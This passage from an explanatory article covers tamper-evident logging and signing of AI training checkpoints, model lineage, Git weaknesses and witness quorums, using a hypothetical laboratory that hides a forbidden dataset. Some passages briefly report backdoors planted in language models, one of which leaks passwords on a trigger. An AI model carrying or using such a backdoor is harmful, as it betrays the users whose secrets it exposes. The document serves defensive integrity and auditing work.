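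A later system, KennyLoggings, reopened this gap by storing its old codes unencrypted next to the log, according to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025). An intruder can delete entries 71 to 80, put back the code from entry 70, and pass the check every time. Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a Linux logging system that keeps the running code in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. If someone damages the log, an auditor can use these copies to find out how much of its beginning is still genuine.

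Zhao and colleagues define security as a game. The attacker gets the current key, the running code and all the encrypted copies, and wins by producing an altered log that the auditor accepts. Shortening the log counts as altering it, but adding entries at the end doesn't, because nothing can stop the attacker from doing that. Zhao and colleagues prove that the attacker has almost no chance of winning if the underlying keyed function is secure.

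The proof applies only to entries that receive a code before the intruder takes full control. Some systems queue new entries before computing their codes, and an intruder can change the entries while they wait. Nitro computes the code as soon as the event happens. Speed also matters because an overloaded recorder drops entries. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the other systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under heavy load, whereas Nitro lost almost none.

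This method does not stop a dishonest laboratory from rewriting its own entries. It relies on the recorder destroying A[63], but the laboratory can keep a copy of that key, or of the first key, from which it can compute all the others. In June it can rewrite entry 63 and give it a valid code. The trusted machine will accept the new version unless it already has the original entries or a later log head. Kelsey acknowledged this limit in an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006).

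One application Schneier and Kelsey list is a computer whose controller wants to rewrite its history. Their scheme would work there only if the controller couldn't copy the early keys. A tamper-resistant smart card might prevent such copying, but a laboratory can read the keys from its own servers' memory.

### Write-once storage

Schneier and Kelsey accept that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries. That takes a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder on the network couldn't delete the record.

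A history tree suits this kind of storage because its finished digests never change and the keeper can write them in a fixed order. Zhao and colleagues describe two systems, HardLog and OmniLog, that send each entry to a device that doesn't allow overwriting. The computer has to wait for each entry to arrive, which slows it down considerably, and many data centres don't have this special equipment. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the computer sign each entry at once and send it to the device after a short delay, so that an intruder could destroy only the last few entries.

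Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. An outsider has less reason to trust it because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a remote auditor can't independently verify that the storage refuses changes. Even if it does, the laboratory can write a second disc with "novels-a" in entry 63 and throw the first one away. A regulator who sees only the second disc would need a log head from the first to notice the swap.

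## Fixing checkpoints and simulation states in the record

Entry 63 contains only the digests of its two checkpoints. The checkpoints are large files on ordinary storage, and the chain doesn't stop anyone from swapping or deleting them. An outsider can't use the digests without the files, so the laboratory needs a repeatable way to turn a checkpoint into a digest and a rule for which checkpoints to keep.

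### From a folder of files to one signed list

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model works with. Google (2025) warns that an attacker can change a model's structure to add a backdoor that only certain inputs trigger. A signature on the weights alone could miss this change. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signature on a manifest that lists every file, because separate signatures can become inconsistent and give users more to check.

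The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, offers a format and free software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first stable version on 4 April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format in June.

To sign checkpoint 63, the software first computes the digest of each file. It can cut a very large file into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the list of results. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, give the formula, with pieces C1 to Cn of 1 GB each by default:

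```
digest of a large file = H( H(C1) ‖ H(C2) ‖ ... ‖ H(Cn) )
```

Splitting the file into pieces lets many processor cores hash them at the same time. A checker has to use the same piece size, because a different size gives a different digest for the same file.

The software then writes the manifest. For checkpoint 63 it might contain these lines, again with made-up digests:

```
config.json           d41a...0c7e
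optimizer.bin         6f92...b830    56 pieces
random-state.bin      13be...94f5
tokenizer.json        a807...2d6c
trainer-state.json    5ce0...f148
weights.bin           c25f...7e19    28 pieces

digest of this list   18c7...b9d2
```

The list has to be in canonical form, with a fixed order and spelling, so that everyone who writes it gets the same bytes. The list's digest is the "checkpoint after" in entry 63. The signature goes into a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to change the model's files.

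The laboratory can sign with an ordinary key or a company certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore, a free signing service, so that nobody has to guard a long-term key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. The software signs the manifest and enters the signature in a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures they didn't make. The signer can then discard the key.

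To check the model, a user's software verifies the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI advises doing this straight after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory, because an intruder could swap a file in between. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone can create a key and use it to put a valid signature on a doctored model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes how operators give the signer's exact identity to an add-on that checks models on computer clusters.

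Reading the files takes most of the time needed to hash a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed how long it took to hash several published models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.9 seconds |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.7 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

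The time jumps between the middle rows because 263 GB doesn't fit in the machine's memory, so the software has to wait for the disk. Signing added about half a second in every case. Hashing a single one-terabyte file took 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to save it.

### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signer can make about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim states something else about it, such as a test score. The table shows how they apply to checkpoint 63.

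| Claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Checkpoint 63 is the set of files with digest 18c7...b9d2 | Hash the files |
| Provenance | Steps 6,201 to 6,300 produced it from checkpoint 62 and the dataset novels-b | Replay the segment |
| Property | It scored 81% on version 4 of the safety test | Run the test again |

Only the integrity claim is easy to check. For the other two, most users have to decide whether to trust the signer. The Coalition's answer to false claims is that users who discover one will trust the signer less. Losing trust may worry a company that publishes models every few months, but it is a weak deterrent to a laboratory that wants to hide one bad segment and doesn't expect to be caught.

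A provenance claim can also be true and still mislead. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Nesbitt explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) that the project's own release process produced the first malicious releases, with valid provenance statements. Attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those files had no such statements, which helped investigators tell the two batches apart. The statements on the first batch correctly named the process that had built the files, but that process was no longer safe. Nesbitt argues in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) that a digest likewise can't show that the bytes were ever the right ones.

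An insider could alter a model after training ends and before the company publishes it, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered version. The Coalition wants a signature as early as possible, and considers another one at publication worthwhile. If the laboratory signs each checkpoint when saving it, an insider has only a few minutes to alter it.

### Who signs models now

Some large publishers sign their models, but the practice is far from universal. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signed every Granite 4.0 model it put on Hugging Face. For Granite 5.0 and later, users verify the signature with a conventional certificate instead of Sigstore, and IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls model signing experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025)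 describes a prototype, tried out by Google's model-sharing site Kaggle, that signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign each change to a repository with a personal key, but fewer than 2% of the models there used this option, according to research from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

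NVIDIA signs models just before publication and the Kaggle prototype signs them at upload, so both leave the gap that worries the Coalition. The signatures also cover only published models, which in the laboratory's case would mean checkpoint 100 but none of the 99 before it.

### What a checkpoint needs for a replay

A customer can run a model with its weights, configuration and tokenizer. An auditor replaying segment 63 needs several more things, because they have to restore the training program to its exact state after step 6,200.

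The largest is the optimizer state. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight at each step. A common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. One of them follows the recent gradients, which are numbers that show how the error would respond to a change in that weight. With a typical setting, the program updates it like this:

```
new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new gradient
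```

Suppose Adam's running average of a weight's gradients is 2, the new gradient is 1, and the decay rate is 0.9. The new average is then 1.9. An auditor who has only the weights must start with an average of zero and gets 0.1, which Adam's correction for low values at the start of a run raises only to 1. The replay therefore moves the weight by the wrong amount from the first step onwards, and an honest laboratory may appear to have lied.

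The checkpoint also needs the current place in the data order, and it needs the step count because most training programs change the size of their steps on a schedule. Finally, it needs the random state, because many programs switch off random parts of the network at each step, and the random state determines which parts come next. The seed alone isn't enough, because it gives the random numbers from the beginning of the run, and by step 6,200 the program has used many of them. Entry 63 already identifies the code, the settings and the data.

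Suppose model-a has 7 billion weights. The training program stores each one in 4 bytes, while the version for customers uses 2. Each of Adam's averages takes another 4 bytes per weight.

| Saved for each checkpoint | Bytes per weight | One checkpoint | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as published | 2 | 14 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Weights as used in training | 4 | 28 GB | 2.8 TB |
| Training weights and optimizer state | 12 | 84 GB | 8.4 TB |
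| Digest only | – | 32 bytes | 3.2 kB |

The other items add very little. All 100 full checkpoints would fit on one large hard disk, so a laboratory that trains a model of this size is unlikely to find storing them too expensive. The largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested has 405 billion weights. A full checkpoint of a model that large takes 4.9 terabytes, and a hundred of them take 486 terabytes. Hashing each one would take about 70 minutes at the speed they measured for that model, so a laboratory might save fewer checkpoints.

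### Which checkpoints to keep

A laboratory that doesn't want to store everything can mix full and smaller checkpoints. Here is what an auditor could do about segment 63 under four rules.

| The laboratory keeps | Storage | The auditor can |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 full checkpoints | 8.4 TB | Replay segment 63 alone |
| Every tenth in full, and the published weights of the rest | 2.1 TB | Start at checkpoint 60, replay three segments and compare the weights after each |
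| Every tenth in full, and digests of the rest | 0.84 TB | Start at checkpoint 60, replay ten segments and compare at checkpoint 70 |
| Digests only | 3.2 kB | Check a file that turns up from somewhere else |

Storing 2.1 terabytes instead of 0.84 lets the auditor measure how far the replayed weights are from the saved ones. The auditor replays from checkpoint 60 in both cases, but a replay rarely ends in exactly the same weights, so its digest usually won't match even if the laboratory is honest. With only a digest, the auditor can't tell a harmless rounding difference from a different dataset.

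A laboratory that keeps only digests can prove very little. Suppose it logs e63a...204f as the digest of checkpoint 62 and deletes the file. The auditor then has nothing to start a replay from. The laboratory might have typed in 64 random characters, and without the file nobody can distinguish them from the digest of a real checkpoint. Even an honest laboratory would have no way to answer an accusation about segment 63. The digest still prevents the laboratory from passing off a newly made file as checkpoint 62.

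The laboratory should set its rule for keeping checkpoints before the run and log each deletion as an event. If it can choose afterwards, it will be tempted to keep the checkpoints around segment 20 and delete those near segment 63, blaming a lack of disk space. The same rule has to cover the datasets, since a replay from a complete checkpoint still fails if the dataset novels-b has been deleted.

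### How each version names its parent

Within the training run, entry 63 gives the digest of checkpoint 62 as its starting point. The line can continue in the same way after training. Every new version gets its own manifest and a signed provenance claim that names its parent by digest. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a new signature whenever someone retrains, fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model, and calls the resulting links signature chaining. For model-a, the record might continue like this:

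```
model-a         parent:   checkpoint 99
                process:  training segment 100

model-a-legal   parent:   model-a
                process:  fine-tuning on contracts, version 2

model-d         parents:  model-a-legal, model-c
                process:  average of the weights, 60% and 40%

model-d-4bit    parent:   model-d
                process:  quantisation to 4 bits
```

The names stand for full digests. Model-d merges the weights of two models with the same structure, so it has two parents and the line of descent becomes a family tree. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller. It rounds 0.8137 and 0.8052 to the same value, so nobody can recover model-d from model-d-4bit.

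Some of these steps are easier to check than others. Merging and simple rounding are short calculations with no random element, so anyone who has the parent models and the right version of the software can repeat them and should get the same digest. Some quantisation methods use sample text to choose the rounding, and the record must then identify that text too. Fine-tuning is training, so checking it requires a replay. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, covers signatures for both the full-precision and the quantised weights.

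IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes a broader document, the AI bill of materials, which lists a model's datasets, their licences, earlier versions and evaluation results in machine-readable form. IBM Research complains that the little information publishers now give is often buried in PDFs and long blog posts.

A parent model's test results don't carry over to its descendants. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, Help Net Security reports. A customer who runs model-d-4bit therefore learns little from a safety score for model-a, and each score should be listed with the digest of the exact model tested.

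The links also run only from child to parent. Model-d names its parents, but model-a's manifest doesn't name model-d, which didn't exist when the manifest was written. If a court orders the laboratory to withdraw everything that depends on segment 63, the laboratory has to search all later records for descendants, and it won't find those that other companies made without telling anyone. A company that fine-tuned model-a in breach of its licence can also sign a claim that its model has a different parent.

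### Why a Git history is not enough

Most software teams already use Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder, and Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories. Each version, or commit, has a digest that covers the folder's contents, the digests of the parent commits, the author, the date and a message. If someone edits an old commit, its digest and all the later ones change, as in the laboratory's log.

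The weak point is the branch name. When a user downloads the "main" branch, Git looks up which commit the name currently points to, and the repository's owner can move the name to another commit. Suppose a commit from January contains a script that loads novels-b. In June the owner edits that commit, lets Git recompute the later ones, and uses a force push to replace the published branch. Anyone who downloads the repository in July gets a chain in which every digest is correct, so checking the chain alone won't reveal the edit.

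The owner can also squash the history, which means replacing, say, 40 commits with one that produces the same files. Programmers often do this to tidy up their work, so a squashed history isn't suspicious in itself. The old commits may survive on the server for a while, but Git eventually deletes commits that no branch or tag leads to. Someone who downloaded the repository before the squash can still prove that it changed, just as a regulator who kept an old log head can.

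Many hosting sites can block force pushes, but an administrator can lift the block. Signed commits don't help much either, because the owner can sign the replacements. The dates in a commit come from the author's computer, and the author can set them to anything.

Git handles huge files poorly, so model repositories often use an extension that stores the weights separately and leaves only a small text file with their digest in the commit. If the owner deletes the weights, the history stays complete, but the file the digest identifies is gone. The OpenSSF software doesn't solve this problem. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), it leaves Git's own files out of the signature by default, so it signs the files of one version but not the history that led to them.

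Git is still useful if the laboratory copies the digest of each commit into its own log when it uses the code. Entry 63 gives the code version as 4e1f9a2, the short form that programmers usually write, but the real entry should contain the whole digest. Seven characters allow only about 268 million values, so the laboratory could make small changes to a different commit until its digest started with the same seven. By default, Git uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same digest in 2017. Newer versions can use SHA-256.

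### Snapshots, events and branches in a simulation

A simulation can often be recorded more cheaply than a training run, because each state follows from the one before it by a fixed rule:

```
next state = F( current state, events, random numbers )
```

F is the software, and the events in the flood model are the day's rainfall and anything the dam's operators do. A checker can compute day 63 from the snapshot of day 60, the events of the next three days, the random state and the right software. The record doesn't need to contain day 63 itself, although including its digest gives the checker something to compare the result with.

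Events usually take far less space than snapshots. If the model divides the valley into 10 million cells and stores three 8-byte numbers for each, a snapshot takes 240 megabytes. Daily snapshots for a year take about 88 gigabytes, and monthly ones about 3. With monthly snapshots, a checker has to recompute up to a month of the simulation to reach a particular day.

The log has to keep the events in order. Say a reservoir holds at most 100 units of water and now contains 90. Rain adds 20 units, and the operators release 30. If the rain comes first, the reservoir overflows, spills 10 units into the valley and ends at 70. If the release comes first, it ends at 80 and nothing overflows. Without the order, a reader of the log can't tell whether the valley flooded. When several processors work on a simulation at once, the order may depend on which one finishes first, so the program has to record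 the order in which it applied the events.

The log should also record inputs from outside the simulation, such as readings from a river gauge that the model checks over the internet, because the gauge will show something different next week. The snapshot should store the current random state, for the same reason as a checkpoint. The recorded software version should include the mathematical libraries the model depends on, and any software update during a run should be logged as a separate event.

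Simulations also make it easy to go back. The consultant can load the snapshot of day 60, open the dam's gates a day earlier and run the same storm again:

```
day 59 --- day 60 --- day 61  --- day 62  --- day 63     dam fails
                 \
                  \-- day 61b --- day 62b --- day 63b    dam holds
```

Every snapshot contains its parent's digest, so both branches trace back to day 60 and pass every check. The digests don't show which branch the consultant meant as the main result. An entry made before the new branch starts has to record that, along with the parent snapshot, the change and the reason. Otherwise the consultant can pick a favourite branch afterwards, as with the 500 seeds.

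An entry therefore needs two positions, one in simulated time and one in the log. The consultant may run the branch in April, a month after the main run, so the log lists day 61b after day 63. A reader who sorts the entries by simulated day would not see that the consultant ran the branch already knowing how the main run ended.

Training runs have branches too. If model-a suddenly gets worse during segment 63, the engineers may return to checkpoint 62 and try again with different data. The log then has two entries for segment 63 and 101 segment entries in total. The laboratory has to keep the entry for the abandoned attempt, because a regulator may be looking for the data used in it.

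### What a digest leaves open

A digest identifies a file without describing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone doesn't show what a model does or how its makers produced it. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. When given the trigger, the model disclosed a project's passwords and keys. Anyone could compute a digest of that model and sign it, and every later check would succeed.

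Comparing two digests doesn't show how much two models differ. Changing the last decimal of one weight completely changes the digest but almost certainly leaves the model's answers the same. Saving identical weights in a different file format also gives a new digest. But researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In all three cases, a checker sees only that the digests don't match, and has to compare the weights or test both models to learn more.

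Tests can't replace the digest, though. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in their guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A backdoored copy of model-a could pass all the laboratory's tests if none contained the trigger, but its digest would differ from the signed one.

Two copies with the same digest can still behave differently. A bank and a games company may both run model-a, but with different instructions, safety filters and settings for how randomly it picks words. The manifest covers none of these unless somebody adds them.

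## Giving the log head to outside witnesses

The digests in entry 63 are only as reliable as the log that contains them, and the laboratory still decides which log head each outsider receives. It could keep two logs and show each to a different reader, which engineers call a split view.

### Two versions of entry 63

Suppose a customer has paid for a model trained on novels-b, a dataset that the regulator forbids. On 14 January the laboratory copies its log of 62 segment entries and adds a different entry 63 to each copy.

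| | Regulator's log | Customer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 62 | the same | the same |
| Dataset in entry 63 | novels-a | novels-b |
| Top digest at 63 entries | 4d7a...e218 | b90c...17f5 |
| Inclusion proof for entry 63 | passes | passes |
| Consistency proof from 62 entries to 63 | passes | passes |

Neither reader can find anything wrong, because each log really did grow from the 62 entries that both had seen before.

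The laboratory can never merge the two logs, because every later log head depends on entry 63. It has to maintain both for as long as anyone checks, and the two readers could expose the deception by comparing their log heads once. If the heads cover the same number of entries, different digests are enough to show that the logs differ. Otherwise the readers can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the laboratory can't produce. Both heads carry the laboratory's signature, so its only excuse would be that somebody stole its signing key.

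### Comparing, printing and timestamping

The simplest remedy is for readers to compare log heads directly, which engineers call gossip. This works for two auditors who talk every week, but the regulator may not know who the customers are, and a customer who wanted novels-b has no reason to call the regulator. In his 2024 talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concludes that gossip doesn't protect against a compromised system. Gossip also tends to reveal mismatches late, because a customer may rely on a log head for months before comparing it with anyone else's.

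The laboratory could print its log head in a newspaper. From 1995 the company Surety published a weekly digest of its customers' records in the classified pages of The New York Times. Everyone who reads an edition sees the same digest, and nobody can take back all the copies. Printing is slow, though, and readers have to know which newspaper to check.

A timestamping service is faster but doesn't prevent a split view, because it doesn't compare the digests it receives. The laboratory could get timestamps for both versions of its log head on the same morning, and those timestamps would only stop it from backdating a third version later.

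The clock should also be independent of the log. In the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, the time comes from the log's own clock and isn't part of the hashed entry. Sigstore acknowledges that the time could therefore change undetected. In the second version, a separate authority supplies the time.

### Anchoring on a blockchain

Anchoring a log means putting its digest on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues group their log entries into batches and send the blockchain a 32-byte digest for each batch, with a link to the previous one. Based on transactions on a test network, they estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per batch.

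A comparison of five ways to secure a log's digest against later changes found that only a public blockchain works for parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. If the laboratory and the regulator have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper.

The laboratory could still create a split view by giving the regulator one blockchain address and the customer another, so that each finds a matching digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues want each operator to publish its address, for example in a signed statement. If two digests then have the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Having the regulator publish the address would be safer, since a dishonest laboratory could sign two statements with different addresses. The blockchain holds only digests, so the laboratory can still refuse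 to hand over the entries.

### One log head and one witness

A witness is an outside party that signs a log head only if it extends the last head the witness signed from that log. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), defines how to request this signature and calls a log head a "checkpoint".

Suppose a witness last signed the laboratory's log at 62 entries. After segment 63, the laboratory sends a request like this one:

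```
old 62
(consistency proof: six digests)

lab.example/model-a
63
b90c...17f5
(signature with the log's key)
```

The first line gives the size at which the witness last signed. The new log head comes after the blank line and starts with the log's name.

The witness first checks that it knows a log of this name and that the signature belongs to that log's key. It compares "old 62" with the size in its own records and, if they differ, refuses and replies with the size it has. Then it uses the six digests to confirm that the first 62 entries haven't changed. If they haven't, the witness saves the new log head and signs this text:

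```
cosignature/v1
time 1768360365
lab.example/model-a
63
b90c...17f5
```

The time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 03:12:45 on 14 January 2026. Under a companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the signature means that this digest belongs to the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen by then. The specification recommends a newer type of signature for new systems, because a quantum computer could forge the older type shown here.

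The laboratory now wants a signature for the version that names novels-a. If it sends "old 62" again, the witness refuses because its record is now at 63. If it sends "old 63" with the other digest, the witness refuses because it already has a different digest for that size. If the laboratory first adds an entry 64 to the false log, it has no valid consistency proof to send. The witness may keep these requests, which could serve as evidence because they carry the laboratory's signature.

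The witness has to save the new log head before it replies, and no other request may come between the check and the save. Otherwise, if requests to sign logs of 63 and 64 entries overlapped, the witness might sign the larger log and then let the slower request set its record back to 63. The laboratory could then get a signature on a second version of entry 64.

The customer receives entry 63, the inclusion proof, the log head and the witness's signature together. The customer's software checks them against witness keys it already has, without contacting the log or the witness. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* shows how to add witnesses to a small service that looks up people's encryption keys. Collecting the signatures delays each new log head by less than a second.

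### How many witnesses have to sign

A single witness might be dishonest or give in to pressure from the laboratory, so readers can require signatures from several witnesses. The number they require is called the quorum. If the quorum is too small, the laboratory can collect enough signatures for two conflicting versions of its log.

Let n be the number of witnesses, q the quorum, and f the number of dishonest witnesses, who will sign anything. The regulator's log head and the customer's need q signatures each, so 2q in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2q − n of them must have signed both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting log heads. If the overlap is larger than f, it includes at least one honest witness, who would have refused. A split view is therefore impossible if

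```
2q − n > f
```

Here is the result for seven witnesses, two of them dishonest:

| Quorum | Smallest overlap | Prevents a split view? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 4 − 7 = 1 | No |
| 5 | 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 × 6 − 7 = 5 | Yes, but two witnesses can block the log |

A quorum of 4 fails if two of the seven witnesses, A to G, are dishonest. If those two are F and G, the laboratory can get A, B, F and G to sign the regulator's version, and C, D, F and G to sign the customer's. A quorum of 5 would require at least three honest signatures for each version, or six in total, but there are only five honest witnesses.

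A larger quorum makes it easier for dishonest witnesses to obstruct the log. If F and G refuse to sign, the log can never reach a quorum of 6, and it reaches 5 only while all the honest witnesses are online. Seven is the smallest group that can tolerate two dishonest members. With six witnesses, the quorum would have to be at least 5 to prevent a split view, and the four honest witnesses could not reach that on their own.

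Estimating f is the difficult part. Sigsum, a project that builds public logs, assumes that at most a certain number of independent witnesses stop following the protocol. Their independence matters because a company that runs three of the seven witnesses can make all three dishonest at once.

Valsorda's keyserver accepts signatures from any two of three witnesses, which belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own firm, Geomys. Two such pairs may share only one witness (2 × 2 − 3 = 1), so the rule guarantees that readers see the same log only if all three witnesses are honest. Geomys also runs the keyserver, so it could cheat by combining its own signature with Google's for one reader and with Mullvad's for another. This is fine for a demonstration, but a laboratory's own witness shouldn't count towards the quorum.

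### Why readers and monitors need the same witnesses

Most customers check only one or two entries. A monitor reads the whole log and looks for entries that shouldn't be there, such as one that names a forbidden dataset. This helps customers only if the monitor sees the same log they do.

Suppose the customer trusts witnesses A, B and C, while the monitor trusts D, E and F. The laboratory can show one log to the first three and another to the rest. Niels, a contributor to Sigsum's mailing list, points out that nobody would notice, even if all six witnesses were honest. Niels suggests that a log's operator should have to commit to a log head before learning which witness is asking, which would make it harder to sort the witnesses into two groups. In the C2SP protocol the log contacts each witness, so the operator knows which witness is involved.

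If a reader requires r signatures and a monitor requires m, from the same n witnesses, the rule becomes

```
r + m − n > f
```

In Valsorda's example, readers require signatures from 3 of 10 witnesses, so monitors need at least 8. The two sets then share at least one witness, which is enough only if all ten are honest. In the group of seven with two dishonest witnesses, a customer could accept four signatures if the monitor required six. The C2SP protocol doesn't yet define how monitors would obtain the extra signatures.

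A log's operator can also hide an entry from a monitor without creating a second version of the log. On 20 January the laboratory could give the monitor a log head from 13 January, when the log had 62 entries. All the signatures on it would be genuine, but it wouldn't cover entry 63. Valsorda's monitoring tool originally had this weakness, and the fix was to check the time on the witnesses' signatures. This works only if the operator keeps collecting new signatures when there are no new entries, as the keyserver does once a day.

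### SCITT's roles and receipts

An outside service can keep the log for the laboratory. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard arrangement for this, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the document in March as RFC 9943. Its examples come from software, but the format also suits statements about other products.

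| Role | In the example | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The laboratory | Signs a statement, such as entry 63 |
| Transparency service | An outside log keeper | Checks the signature and its own published rules, logs the statement and returns a receipt |
| Relying party | The customer | Checks the receipt before using the model |
| Auditor | A firm that the regulator hires | Checks that the service's log is correct and consistent |

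A receipt is an inclusion proof signed by the service. The laboratory attaches it to entry 63, and the customer can check the receipt offline. If the entry is confidential, the laboratory can register its digest instead. It can also register the entry with several services and attach all their receipts.

The service records when it added each statement, so a late registration can be a sign that an approval was backdated. Readers can't assume that issuers registered their statements in the order they signed them unless the service's rules require it.

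A receipt alone doesn't rule out a split view. The standard requires a service to show everyone the same sequence of statements but lets it choose the method, such as trusted hardware, agreement among several computers, or cryptographic evidence. The customer should therefore also ask whether outside witnesses sign the service's log heads.

Birkholz and colleagues write, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." The laboratory can register an entry 63 that names novels-a from the start, and the receipt will show only that the laboratory made this claim. It can also leave the segment out. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A customer who follows this advice will reject an unregistered approval that somebody presents, but the advice doesn't help them notice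 the omission of a segment they have never heard of.

The standard also lets a service recover from a stolen signing key by rolling its log back to a point before the theft and continuing with a new key. This removes any honest statements logged after that point. A service colluding with the laboratory could falsely claim a theft to remove entry 63. The customer's old receipt would then prove little, because a thief could have signed it. If the customer also had the witnesses' signatures from January, those signatures would still show that the entry existed then.

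### Public witnesses in 2026

Several outside witnesses are free to use today, but most are still for testing. The Witness Network maintains shared lists of logs, and its witnesses automatically accept the logs on the lists they follow. Valsorda added the keyserver to the testing list by submitting three lines of text.

In April 2026, Google's TrustFabric team was running a test witness and a staging witness, a near-final trial version. According to Transparency.dev, the team's website, it was still preparing a production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a test witness, a staging witness, and a production witness with no launch date. IPng load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, so capacity doesn't seem to be delaying the launch. Geomys also runs a staging witness, and *The Navigli Staging Witness* tells users to expect bugs.

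The TrustFabric team has also given trusted people 15 small purpose-built computers, called ArmoredWitness devices, to look after. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that the team's reputation stands behind all of them. A cautious reader would count the 15 devices as one witness when applying the overlap rule.

Some publishers sign their models through Sigstore's log. In October 2025, Sigstore promised in *Rekor v2 GA* that the new version of the log would "soon" have witnessing built in. It later decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future because switching would break some users' software.

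Web browsers may do more than AI laboratories to encourage outside witnessing. The IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025) describes website certificates that combine the issuer's signature with those of outside parties who check the issuer's log. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that organisations could apply from July to have Chrome accept their test signers. If browsers come to depend on these signers, more organisations will have a reason to run reliable ones, though those organisations may not want to sign an AI laboratory's log.

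In the meantime, a laboratory could ask its regulator, a university and some customers to run witnesses. The work is light because a witness has to store only one log head per log.

### Before the first signature and between signatures

A witness doesn't read the entries, so it will sign a log even if an entry names the wrong dataset. The laboratory can therefore keep its log private, since the witness learns only how many entries there are and when the number grows. But a witness that stores only one log head can't restore the log if the laboratory destroys it. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a signer to promise more, for example that it has copied the whole log. The laboratory would then have to show it the entries.

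A new witness has no earlier version of the log to compare, so the laboratory sends "old 0" without a proof, and the witness accepts whatever history the log head contains. If the laboratory signs up its first witnesses in June, it can rewrite entry 63 in May and nobody will notice. Niels argues that a reader who sees a single signature has to assume it is the witness's first. Only two signatures from the same witness show that the later version of the log still contains everything in the earlier one. The laboratory should therefore get its first signatures before training starts and keep every signed log head, since the witnesses may not keep copies.

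The operator could also abandon an inconvenient log and start another under a new name and key, which a witness would treat as a different log. To prevent this, the regulator can record the log's name and key before the run and accept only that log.

The laboratory can change an entry until witnesses sign a log head that covers it. If it collects signatures every midnight, an entry written at 03:12 can be changed for almost 21 hours. Cost is a poor reason for long intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring a log on a blockchain every hour would cost about $20 a year. The public witnesses charge nothing.

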